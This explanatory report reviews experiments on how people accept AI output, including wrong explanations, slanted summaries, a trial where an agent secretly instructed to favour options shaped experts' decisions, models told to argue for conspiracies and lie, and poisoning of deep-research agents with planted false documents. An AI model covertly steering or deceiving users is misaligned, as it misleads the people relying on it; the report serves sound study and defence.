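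The most worrying pattern involved nine people in the ranking task. They paused for a long time over their answers, then went back to the chatbot and typed, deleted and retyped. One of their questions was "But there is no air on the moon?", the right objection to taking matches. Yet these participants ended up with high scores. One of them said, after discussing the disagreement with the chatbot, that "it convinced me". This resembles the strong form of automation bias, in which people have reason to doubt the machine and follow it anyway. The nine made the mistake of taking their doubts to the source that had misled them. In the summarizing task, a participant with doubts could have settled them by reading the article.

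### Wrong explanations and source passages

An earlier experiment gives acceptance rates, though for a model now long out of date. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia to create statements meant to fool other people. Each worker judged 20 claims, half true and half false, with no time limit.

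Si and colleagues divided the workers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had retrieved. A third saw a verdict and a short explanation that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, and a fourth saw both the explanation and the passages. The last group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

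GPT-3.5 gave the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims. The table reports these claims separately, including for the groups that never saw GPT-3.5's verdicts.

| What readers saw | Correct answers where GPT-3.5 was right | Correct answers where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
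| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong, 65% of the answers from people who read its explanation agreed with it. People who judged the same claims without help were wrong 51% of the time, so the explanation accounts for only about 14 points. People who read the passages were wrong 46% of the time, which makes that gap 19 points. Each reader saw only about four wrong explanations and each group had 16 readers, so the 95% margin around either gap is about 17 points. It is therefore fairly clear that readers did worse with wrong explanations than with passages, but less certain that they did worse than with no help.

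The group that saw both the explanation and the passages most resembles an analyst who has a summary and its sources. These readers spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly longer than those who had only the passages, so they probably did read the passages. They still agreed with the wrong explanation 57% of the time, 11 points more than readers of the passages alone. The groups were small enough that this gap could be chance, but the results give no sign that having the sources on screen makes a wrong explanation harmless.

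Readers took about one minute per claim with explanations, against 2.5 minutes with the passages, and overall accuracy was almost the same (74% with explanations and 73% with passages). On these figures, explanations would give higher average accuracy than passages whenever the model was wrong less than about 30% of the time, if readers kept treating right and wrong explanations as they did here. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, so explanations would probably give higher average accuracy now. For an intelligence service, though, a good average offers little reassurance if the remaining errors go into reports unnoticed, or if an adversary has chosen them.

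Si and colleagues also asked readers how they reached their answers. Among readers who had only the explanation and rejected a wrong one, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave the Massachusetts town where he died and the New York cemetery. Readers can spot such contradictions without source documents. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will lose one of their main ways of catching errors, and they could accept a larger share of the remaining errors even as the number of errors falls.

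### Do reasons make a false verdict more convincing?

Si and colleagues never showed readers a verdict without an explanation, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) did separate them, but with GPT-3, an even older model. In that study, 589 people in the United States rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict and could revise their answer. About half of the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

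One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called this true and described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh. The experimenters selected explanations that stayed close to the headline and weren't repetitive, so participants saw GPT-3's most plausible explanations.

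A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, apparently compared with a correct verdict. Adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 points. Wrong verdicts reduced belief in true headlines by a larger amount, and explanations again added to the effect. These shifts in average belief can't be converted into acceptance rates, because someone who moves from 1.5 to 2.2, for example, still thinks the headline is false.

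Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. But the difference may come from the rating scale. If someone has already rated a false headline 2, an honest explanation can lower the rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can raise it by three. Deceptive explanations would then produce bigger changes even if they were no more persuasive. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between wrong verdicts with and without reasons, which is the more useful result.

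Danry and colleagues' results on logic fit what Si and colleagues found. For false headlines, a deceptive explanation was 0.35 points less convincing when its reasons did not support its verdict. Participants who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were not measurably better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. That last result comes from one of many tests and relies on self-rated knowledge, so it is weak evidence about trained specialists.

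Participants had no documents to check the explanations against, so the experiment measures belief rather than automation bias.

Experimenters can also get the facts wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), includes a second group of participants who judged trivia. One of its printed examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone who accepted this supposed error was right. The published results cover only the headlines, but a mistake like this in the answer key would distort any acceptance rate that included the question.

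Later work found that newer models can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The experimenters told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across four experiments and several leading models, belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it. Arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy.

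Some results were more reassuring. Corrections reversed the false beliefs, and the model that promoted the conspiracy had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. The second finding would matter a great deal if it also held for reports, because an analyst's errors do harm mainly when they appear in one. But people may hold back a doubtful conspiracy theory from their friends for reasons that wouldn't stop them from repeating a mundane false detail about a railway.

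### Slant without a false sentence

A summary can also mislead without containing anything false. In the invented case of the armoured brigade, a summary that opens with the flatcars and mentions the fuel depot last could leave a minister with a different impression from one that reverses the order.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues tested how slanted summaries affect people's willingness to buy. They gave 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or a model's summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative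 increase of about 62%.

The effect is large partly because the researchers chose examples in which the summary had changed the tone dramatically, for instance from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), measured how often the tone changes. A model labelled 1,000 reviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the review's in 14.5% to 34.5% of cases, depending on which of four models wrote the summaries. But only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries went from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The 32-point gap therefore reflects unusually slanted summaries, and an ordinary summary would have a much smaller effect.

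Shoppers are probably easier to sway than analysts. Someone choosing a headlamp in an experiment has nothing at stake and nobody to answer to. The shoppers also read only the review or only the summary, so they could not notice the change of tone. An analyst can open the original and usually has other documents that suggest a different conclusion. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), a closer parallel to an analyst's work, reports that the bias had less effect on people who knew more about AI, though the link was weak.

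Analysts may find it harder than shoppers to discover that a summary misled them. A shopper who buys a bad headlamp because of a slanted summary can discover the problem by using it. But when a brigade stays put, an analyst may never learn whether the evidence always pointed that way or someone changed the order at the last minute.

Alessa and colleagues also compared the wording of each summary with the beginning, middle and end of its source, and found that models gave too much weight to the beginning in about 10% of cases. This isn't always a fault, since many writers put the most important point first, but an intelligence report may put its caveats last. If the railway clerk admits only in the final line to repeating hearsay, a summary that favours the opening will tend to leave that out.

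### Acceptance rates so far

The table lists these experiments and the deepCOM test on German soldiers, with a dash in each empty cell. Only the two rows from Si and colleagues have both an acceptance rate and a control rate. Liu and colleagues give no average acceptance rate for any task, and they had no control for the summary or the trip. Their ranking task had a control, but its score isn't a share of errors accepted. The Danry and Costello studies measured changes in belief, and the shopping study had no wrong answer to accept. Nitzl and colleagues didn't publish how many soldiers repeated deepCOM's two wrong answers. The table has no row for omission errors because none of these experiments measured them.

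| Study | Participants | Task | Kind of error | Acceptance rate | Control rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 77 people from two universities | Summarize an article | 11 false details | — | — |
| Liu and colleagues | Same people | Plan a trip | 20 false facts | — | — |
| Liu and colleagues | Same people | Rank survival items | Wrong ranking with reasons | — (rankings worse than unaided) | — |
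| Si and colleagues | 16 online workers per group | Judge claims with an explanation | Wrong verdict and explanation | 65% | 51% unaided; 46% with passages |
| Si and colleagues | 16 online workers per group | Judge claims with an explanation and passages | Wrong verdict and explanation | 57% | 46% with passages |
| Danry and colleagues | 589 US volunteers | Rate news headlines | Wrong verdicts, with or without reasons | — | — |
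| Costello and colleagues | 3,996 Americans | Discuss a conspiracy theory | False arguments | — | — |
| Alessa and colleagues | 70 people | Decide whether to buy a product | Slanted summary | — (84% would buy) | — (52% would buy) |
| Nitzl and colleagues | 29 soldiers, 14 of them with deepCOM | Answer questions from news texts | Two wrong answers | — | — |

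## How far do a model's draft judgments move the analyst's own?

An analyst who doubts a fact in a summary can open the source and check it. Draft judgments are harder to check, because informed people can reasonably disagree about what the same evidence shows. If the analyst's judgment matches the model's, it is difficult to tell whether the analyst agreed with the model or just deferred to it.

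In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, a randomised trial of this problem. The trial used an AI agent, a language model that can also run code and carry out a task in steps. The paper describes the usual assumption about such tools, that the agent does the calculations and gives advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

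### Four choices and a recommendation

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. The participants were data professionals, but like intelligence analysts they had ambiguous evidence, several reasonable ways to read it and a client who wanted a recommendation.

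The client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and would consider it worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Participants spent about an hour analysing the data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then submitted an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

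They had to make four analytical decisions along the way. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for each decision, and the table gives them in plainer words.

| Decision | Two defensible options | Why the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | A farm can raise its yield by spending more |
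| How to compare farms | Compare results after adjusting for other differences, or compare changes over time | Farms that joined may have been better run from the start |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those that enrolled | Volunteers may benefit more than other farms would |
| How to weight farms | By production, or equally | Large farms dominate if production counts |
| What to recommend | Extend the service, or end it | This is what the board acts on |

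For each participant and each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. As KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option, but also to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants were not told that their agent had an assigned lean, and none guessed.

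### From 86% agreement to a 72-point effect

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If people followed the agent equally often whichever option it favoured, 86% chose A when it leaned toward A and 14% chose A when it leaned toward B. The effect of the agent's lean was therefore 72 percentage points. The result is the same if people followed one lean more than the other. For example, agreement of 92% in one group and 80% in the other would also average 86%, and the difference would be 92 minus 20, or 72 points.

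Put another way, the coin flip settled about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, people would have made the same choice whichever way the coin fell, and in half of those the agent happened to be on their side. Adding these 14 to the 72 gives the 86% agreement. (This assumes that nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it.)

Fifty people making four decisions each gives about 200 choices. If these were all independent, the 95% margin of error on the 72-point effect would be roughly 10 points. At the other extreme, if each person either always followed the agent or never did, the margin would be about 19 points, and the effect would still be very large.

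When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time. This was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them, which implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed. However, the 60% probably rests on few decisions. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. That leaves fewer than 50 decisions in which the participant could have gone first, and the agent would have disagreed in only about half of them. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

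The agent's lean had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, moving participants by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each participant made only one recommendation, so the estimate comes from 50 choices and is compatible with anything from no effect to a fairly large one.

But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. Someone who measures yield per hectare and weights farms by production may get a different estimate from someone who makes the opposite choices, and the estimate largely determines whether the service clears the board's threshold. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions alone, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This was an exploratory analysis, and the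 four leans, each set by a coin flip, had 16 possible combinations, with about three participants for each. The same prediction rule might do somewhat worse with new people. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would work the same way in intelligence. In the invented case of the armoured brigade, a model might suggest counting the move from the first train and treating the clerk's report as the only specific evidence. An analyst who accepts both suggestions will probably arrive at "likely" without the model ever proposing that word.

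### Why 86% is not an error rate

Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial measures the agent's influence. Measuring how often participants accept the agent's errors would require decisions on which the agent was wrong.

That rate would presumably be lower than 86%, though how much lower is unknown. An expert has reason to object to a wrong suggestion, and this agent was instructed to back down when the data clearly contradicted it.

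The only outcome in the trial that resembles an error is a recommendation that conflicts with the participant's own estimate, such as ending a service that the participant had just found worthwhile. The agent's lean raised the rate of such recommendations by an estimated 23 points, but this was not significant either (p = 0.110). A larger trial should test this effect again, because if it is real, it would show that people set aside their own findings to agree with a machine.

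There is also a reasonable case for deferring, because when two options are about equally good, taking a capable assistant's suggestion saves time without lowering quality. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, so the unaided analyses fall outside the randomised comparison, and some of the gap may reflect who did them. But the gap is large, and an analyst who refused the agent's help to stay independent could easily have done worse work.

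One reason not to defer is that many analysts will be deferring to the same model. In the trial, the coin flips made the agents disagree with one another. KIberblick reports that when the agent was left to choose on its own, it picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. An agent that wasn't instructed to advocate would probably push less hard, but it would push nearly everyone in the same direction. A choice that is defensible in general can also be wrong for a particular client. If the cooperative's members were struggling with the price of fertiliser, measuring yield per hectare would not capture that problem.

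### How participants explained their choices

After the task, Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their decisions. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some of them almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. (This 77% is a share of participants and has nothing to do with the 77% of decisions on which the agent spoke first.)

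These figures are easy to overinterpret. People justifying a statistical method normally give the reasons for it and leave out who suggested it. An expert who chose to measure yield per hectare unaided might also give the same arguments, since there are only so many good ones. To find out how much of the 77% is due to the agent, the researchers would need to know how often people used those arguments without having heard them from it. The near-verbatim answers are harder to explain without the agent's influence.

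Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so the low rate of mentions does not mean they had forgotten what happened either. Slightly more than half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been right in a narrow sense, because the recommendation the agent leaned toward had little clear effect. Many of them presumably derived their recommendation from their estimate, though they had less reason to call that estimate their own.

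A reviewer can learn little about the agent's influence from an analyst's written justification. Participants who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as the other participants. The US disclosure rules don't help, because an analyst who believes the reasoning is their own won't know there is any influence to disclose.

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. Both probably happened. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which suggests they were going along. The agent seldom explained why a competent expert might prefer the other option. Participants who abandoned a position they had already taken are more likely to have been persuaded, though some may have held their first view loosely.

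### Limits of the trial

The agent was instructed to advocate, unlike ordinary agents. The participants did only one task, with synthetic data, and they knew the methods but were new to farming. An intelligence analyst who has followed one army for ten years would start the brigade question with stronger views. But nearly a third of the participants had no more than two years of professional experience in analysis, as do some people in intelligence.

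Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网. But with only 50 people, the trial could have detected only a large difference between, say, veterans and beginners, so expertise may still give some protection.

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but KIberblick notes that the first 17 participants had already started by then. Registering a plan before anyone takes part keeps researchers from choosing whom to exclude or which comparison to feature after seeing some data. The late registration can't plausibly account for the main result. To raise agreement from 50% to 86%, the researchers would have had to exclude 36 people who defied the agent on every decision. The effect on the recommendation is more fragile, since a few participants could move it across the usual threshold for significance.

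Joren and Tamkin work for Anthropic, and Herdağdelen took part through its fellowship programme. A company that sells a coding agent has an interest in saying that customers remain in charge, but the trial found the opposite, so that interest seems unlikely to have biased the result. Anthropic is also known for research on AI risks, which gives it some interest in a striking result. A repeat by outside researchers with another company's agent would test for bias better than speculation about motives.

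### When flawed advice still helps

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, so researchers can use them to test whether a model's draft judgments make people more accurate. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues recruited 1,152 online volunteers in November 2023 and asked them six questions about the end of December, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month. The researchers followed rules they had set in advance to exclude 161 people who failed an attention check or never used the assistant, leaving 991.

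Each participant had one of three assistants and, after a first exchange, could use it as much or as little as they liked. The sound assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to follow the habits of unusually accurate forecasters, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The flawed assistant was the same model, prompted to be overconfident and ignore such base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that did not give forecasts.

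Schoenegger and colleagues divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, so that they could compare questions about such different things. Lower scores are better. The table also gives the forecasts each assistant made when the researchers asked it directly.

| Question | Sound assistant's own forecast | Flawed assistant's own forecast | Error: control | Error: with sound assistant | Error: with flawed assistant |
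|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
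| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| All six | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The flawed assistant's own forecasts were worse than the sound assistant's on every question. But people who used the flawed assistant had errors 28% smaller than the control group's, and people who used the sound one had errors 24% smaller. The difference between the two groups of users was not significant.

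Much of this oddity comes from the Bitcoin question. Many participants apparently confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin and gave numbers that were far too low. The flawed assistant's users gave a median answer 100,000 times as large, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the sound assistant reduced errors by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the data, but it makes more sense than the first analysis.

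Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that an assistant with deliberately bad habits still helped because discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. Results on the flights question suggest a simpler explanation, that when people's own guesses are widely scattered, an assistant can help a lot just by supplying a number of about the right size. The flawed assistant's forecast there was 46% too high, but its users had an average error of only 0.03. Few members of the public know whether the world has ten thousand commercial flights in operation or ten million, so a 46% error is small compared with the spread of the control group's guesses.

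The medians fit this explanation, because a few absurd guesses raise an average a great deal but barely affect a median. Without the Bitcoin question, the median-based error was 0.11 with the sound assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the flawed assistant. The flawed assistant apparently prevented some wildly wrong forecasts but made the typical forecast worse. With the Bitcoin question included, however, the flawed assistant had the lowest median-based error too, and Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about its effect on a group's combined forecast.

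Whether bad advice does harm therefore depends on what the person would have done without it. Trained analysts already know roughly how large an army or a fuel depot is, so they make few wild guesses that a flawed assistant could prevent, and its errors would matter more. This is a reason to expect flawed advice to have worse effects on professionals than on the public, at least on subjects the professionals know well.

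The experiment doesn't establish how many people adopted the assistant's number. Its control group also had a weak model rather than no model. GPT-4 Turbo is now three years old, although a current model with the same bad instructions could presumably give equally bad forecasts in more convincing prose.

### More sources and less accurate forecasts

*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studies financial analysts at their normal work. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added a language-model tool, Mercury, to the platform that many analysts already used. Mercury answers questions in ordinary language from FactSet's databases and produces charts and presentation material. The paper examines reports that stockbrokers' analysts wrote about American companies before and after Mercury's release, from January 2022 to October 2024. The sample has 46,853 observations from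 413 teams of analysts.

After the launch, the number of sources in reports citing FactSet rose by 26%, topics by 24% and analytical methods by 21%, relative to the change in reports that did not cite it. Reports citing FactSet also became more likely to come out within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company. Shares also traded less around the reports' release, which may mean that investors found the reports less informative.

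A citation of FactSet is only a proxy for use of Mercury. Some analysts who cited FactSet probably never used Mercury, and others used ChatGPT or a similar tool without citing it. Xue and colleagues argue that these misclassifications make their estimates conservative. That is true if the other tools had similar effects. But if ChatGPT made the comparison group's forecasts more accurate, FactSet users could have scored lower without forecasting any worse, because the measure of accuracy is relative.

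Analysts also chose when to cite FactSet, and the share of reports that did so rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing reports from the same analysts, and they found no similar shift among users of three rival platforms, but they acknowledge that they can't eliminate the problem. The study is good evidence that richer reports don't necessarily contain better forecasts, but weaker evidence that Mercury caused the decline.

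### Overreliance or overload?

One explanation for the decline is overreliance, in which analysts accept the tool's output without checking it enough. Xue and colleagues favour another explanation, overload, in which the tool finds more evidence than a busy person can verify and weigh, so the forecast gets worse even though the evidence is sound.

Their main evidence is that accuracy fell mostly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. Analysts with more time showed little or no decline. This pattern is as consistent with overreliance as with overload, because people who are short of time are also the most likely to skip checking.

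After the launch, reports citing FactSet contained more conflicting signals about whether earnings would rise or fall, and reports with more conflicting signals tended to have less accurate forecasts. An analyst who had simply adopted the machine's account of a company would probably have written a more consistent report. The loss of accuracy was not concentrated in the quickest reports, which suggests that haste was not the whole explanation.

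Xue and colleagues also trained a statistical program to predict earnings from the same reports. Its accuracy did not fall after the launch, even for the busy analysts, and they conclude that the information was good but the analysts processed it poorly. But the program worked from counts of positive and negative signals, the companies' financial data, and other analysts' recent forecasts. It could do well from the last two even if some statements in the reports were false, so the test can't rule out that analysts accepted a few bad figures from the tool.

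On balance, information overload is the better explanation for the financial analysts, but it can't explain Anthropic's trial. The agent in that trial made one suggestion at a time, and participants' choices moved in the direction determined by a coin flip. Too much information would make choices more erratic without pulling them toward a randomly chosen side.

An experiment could use this difference to separate overreliance from overload. In the brigade case, a researcher could have the model lean toward a high probability for half the analysts and a low one for the rest, and within each half give some analysts four documents and others forty. Overreliance would move the analysts' probabilities toward the model's, while overload would make their probabilities vary more with forty documents than with four, whichever way the model leaned. If the model also moved the analysts' probabilities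 further when they had forty documents, overload would be making overreliance worse.

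## What happens when the deception is in the source documents?

In most experiments so far, researchers controlled the model's text directly, by planting errors in it or telling the model which option to favour. An adversary outside the agency can rarely do that, but can publish a false document that the model may later read. The model could then summarize the document accurately, cite it correctly and still mislead the analyst.

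Checking a summary against its source doesn't help when the source itself is deceptive. In the invented case of the armoured brigade, an analyst who doubts that the railway will carry tanks can open the clerk's report and find that it mentions only heavy equipment. But if an adversary had forged the report, the summary would match it. The analyst would have to doubt the report itself and look for evidence elsewhere. If there is none within reach, believing the summary isn't automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, though the minister still gets the false claim.

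### The path to the minister

A false document has to get through four steps to affect an assessment. The agency collects it, the system retrieves it when an analyst asks a question, the model includes the false claim in a summary, and the analyst accepts the claim and repeats it in the assessment.

Suppose 100 false documents claim that the brigade is about to go on leave. The numbers below are invented, and the first row combines collection with retrieval.

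| Step | Share that gets through | Documents left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency collects the document and the system retrieves it | 0.3 | 30 |
| The model carries the claim into the summary | 0.6 | 18 |
| The analyst accepts the claim | 0.5 | 9 |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, so 9% of the false documents affect the assessment.

Each share applies only to the documents that got through the previous step, which matters when researchers measure the steps separately. Suppose 50 documents are crude and 50 are polished. The system retrieves 10 crude and 20 polished documents, the model carries over 2 crude and 16 polished ones, and analysts accept 9 polished ones and no crude ones. The totals match those in the table.

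Now suppose one laboratory tests the model on an even mix of crude and polished documents, and another tests analysts on the same mix. The model would carry over 20% of the crude documents and 80% of the polished ones, or 50% on average. The analysts would accept none of the crude documents and 56% of the polished ones, or 28% on average. Multiplying these results gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.28, or about 4%, which is less than half the true figure. The estimate is too low because the earlier steps remove most of the crude documents, so the documents that reach analysts are more convincing than average.

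Most technical tests put false documents into a system and check whether its output repeats the false claims. They don't measure how analysts respond to that output, so they can't provide the 0.5 in the table or the 9% at the end.

### How research agents handle a false source

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on "deep research" agents, which break a question into parts, run many searches and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a model invent a false conclusion and write documents supporting it. They checked the conclusions by hand against authoritative sources, and added the documents to the agents' search results without publishing anything on the web.

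The main experiment tested two open-source agents, each running on three different models. When a false document was present, 54.7% of reports endorsed its false conclusion. Reports that only mentioned or rebutted the claim did not count as endorsements. No report reached the false conclusion without the document, so the whole 54.7% is due to it. This figure reflects retrieval and the model's summary, but not collection, because the researchers had put the documents within the agents' reach.

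The 54.7% figure comes from documents that looked like research papers from respected institutions. Agents were less easily misled when the same claims appeared in social media posts, so the figure is probably too high for the mix of sources an agency collects.

Adding more false documents made little difference. One misled the agents 54.7% of the time, and five misled them 58.3% of the time. If each document had an independent 54.7% chance of misleading them, five would have done so about 98% of the time. The agents apparently accepted some false conclusions easily and others hardly ever, however many documents supported them. Adding documents had a larger effect on Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, which was misled 27% of the time with one false document and 54% with three.

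The timing of the false material mattered much more. Agents endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the material before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they saw it just before writing the report. An agent that sees it early may find better evidence in later searches, but one that is about to write tends to use what it has.

Before the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues asked five models, including the three that ran the agents, to check each document with a search engine, and kept only the documents that all five identified as misleading. The agents therefore had the means to catch every one, but often didn't run the check. This failure to check resembles weak automation bias in people. An adversary's documents might be harder to recognize, because nobody would have filtered out the ones that fooled a model.

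Telling the agents to verify their sources helped, but many reports still contained the false conclusion. In tests on one of the two agents, it appeared in 60–76% of reports without any defence, depending on the model. An instruction to treat unconfirmed information with caution reduced this to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%. For one model, combining the two defences worked slightly worse than using either alone.

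One likely reason is that the second agent searched the same contaminated collection and could find the false document again. Similarly, some students in Liu and colleagues' ranking task took their doubts back to the chatbot that had misled them. Checking a summary requires evidence from outside the documents and the system that produced it.

One model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, wrote the false documents, powered a third of the agents in the main experiment and judged whether each report had endorsed the false conclusion. The researchers compared its judgments with those of human annotators, but a separate judge would have been better.

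Another defence is to rank sources by credibility before the model reads them. *AuthRank* (2025) tests this on a collection of about 300 excerpts imitating cyber threat intelligence, which is reporting on hackers and their methods. In one set of five test cases, false excerpts competed with established information about known hacking groups. One case was designed to make the model link the group Cozy Bear to China, but the model relied on Wikipedia and answered correctly.

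Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and Cozy Bear is an easy one because so much has been published about the group, whereas intelligence services care most about questions on which little is known. The agencies also believed the fabricator Curveball, so a system that used their assessment of him would have ranked his reports highly.

### Ten professionals and a small model

The best-known test of human readers predates ChatGPT. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) asked ten cybersecurity professionals at US defence contractors to tell real threat reports from machine-written ones. The participants had 2 to 30 years' experience, averaging 15.

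The fakes came from a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that was far smaller than current models. The researchers trained it further on security news, records of software flaws and reports about hacking groups. To make each fake, they gave it the first sentence of a real text and let it write the rest. Each professional labelled 28 real texts and 28 fakes as true or false, without using a search engine. No one saw both a real text and the fake based on it.

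| | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| 280 judgments of real texts | 206 (74%) | 74 (26%) |
| 280 judgments of machine-written texts | 220 (79%) | 60 (21%) |

On its own, the 79% acceptance rate makes the professionals look gullible. But they accepted real texts about as often and rejected a quarter of them. The 5-point gap between real and fake is within the margin of error, which is about 7 points if the answers were independent. They were right in 266 of 560 judgments, or 47.5%, which is about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. (The paper also gives their accuracy as 36.8%, but that figure contradicts its own table.)

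The experiment measured whether the fakes were plausible, not automation bias. At work, the professionals could have looked up a hacking group in seconds. But they knew that some of the texts were fake, a warning analysts don't get when they read reports at work.

Some of the machine-written text was true. One fake described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, as Russian and based in Moscow, but Ranade and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the text was partly true. They don't report how much of each fake was false, so some of the professionals who labelled a fake as true may have been responding to its accurate parts.

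The fakes that professionals caught tended to contain more language errors. GPT-2 often made such errors, but current models rarely do, so readers have lost that clue. A summary can remove the errors from even a clumsy forgery, because the model rewrites the content in clean prose. It can also leave out who published a claim, when, and whether anyone else reported it, which analysts should consider under Directive 203. Analysts may therefore catch fewer forgeries when they read a summary instead of the documents. An experimenter could test this by giving half of a group the documents and the other half the summary.

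In the same paper, the researchers ran fake text through a system that extracts facts from threat reports and stores them in a database. They then queried the database about the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers compromised widely used network-monitoring software. The answer listed four methods of attack, two from real reports and two from the fake text. The researchers showed that false text could enter the database and that professionals could find false text believable, but no participant used the contaminated database.

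### What the research has measured since

Five years later, few researchers have tried to connect them. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies related to open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly or commercially available information. That total includes 14 studies on unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing, and the detailed findings come from 48.

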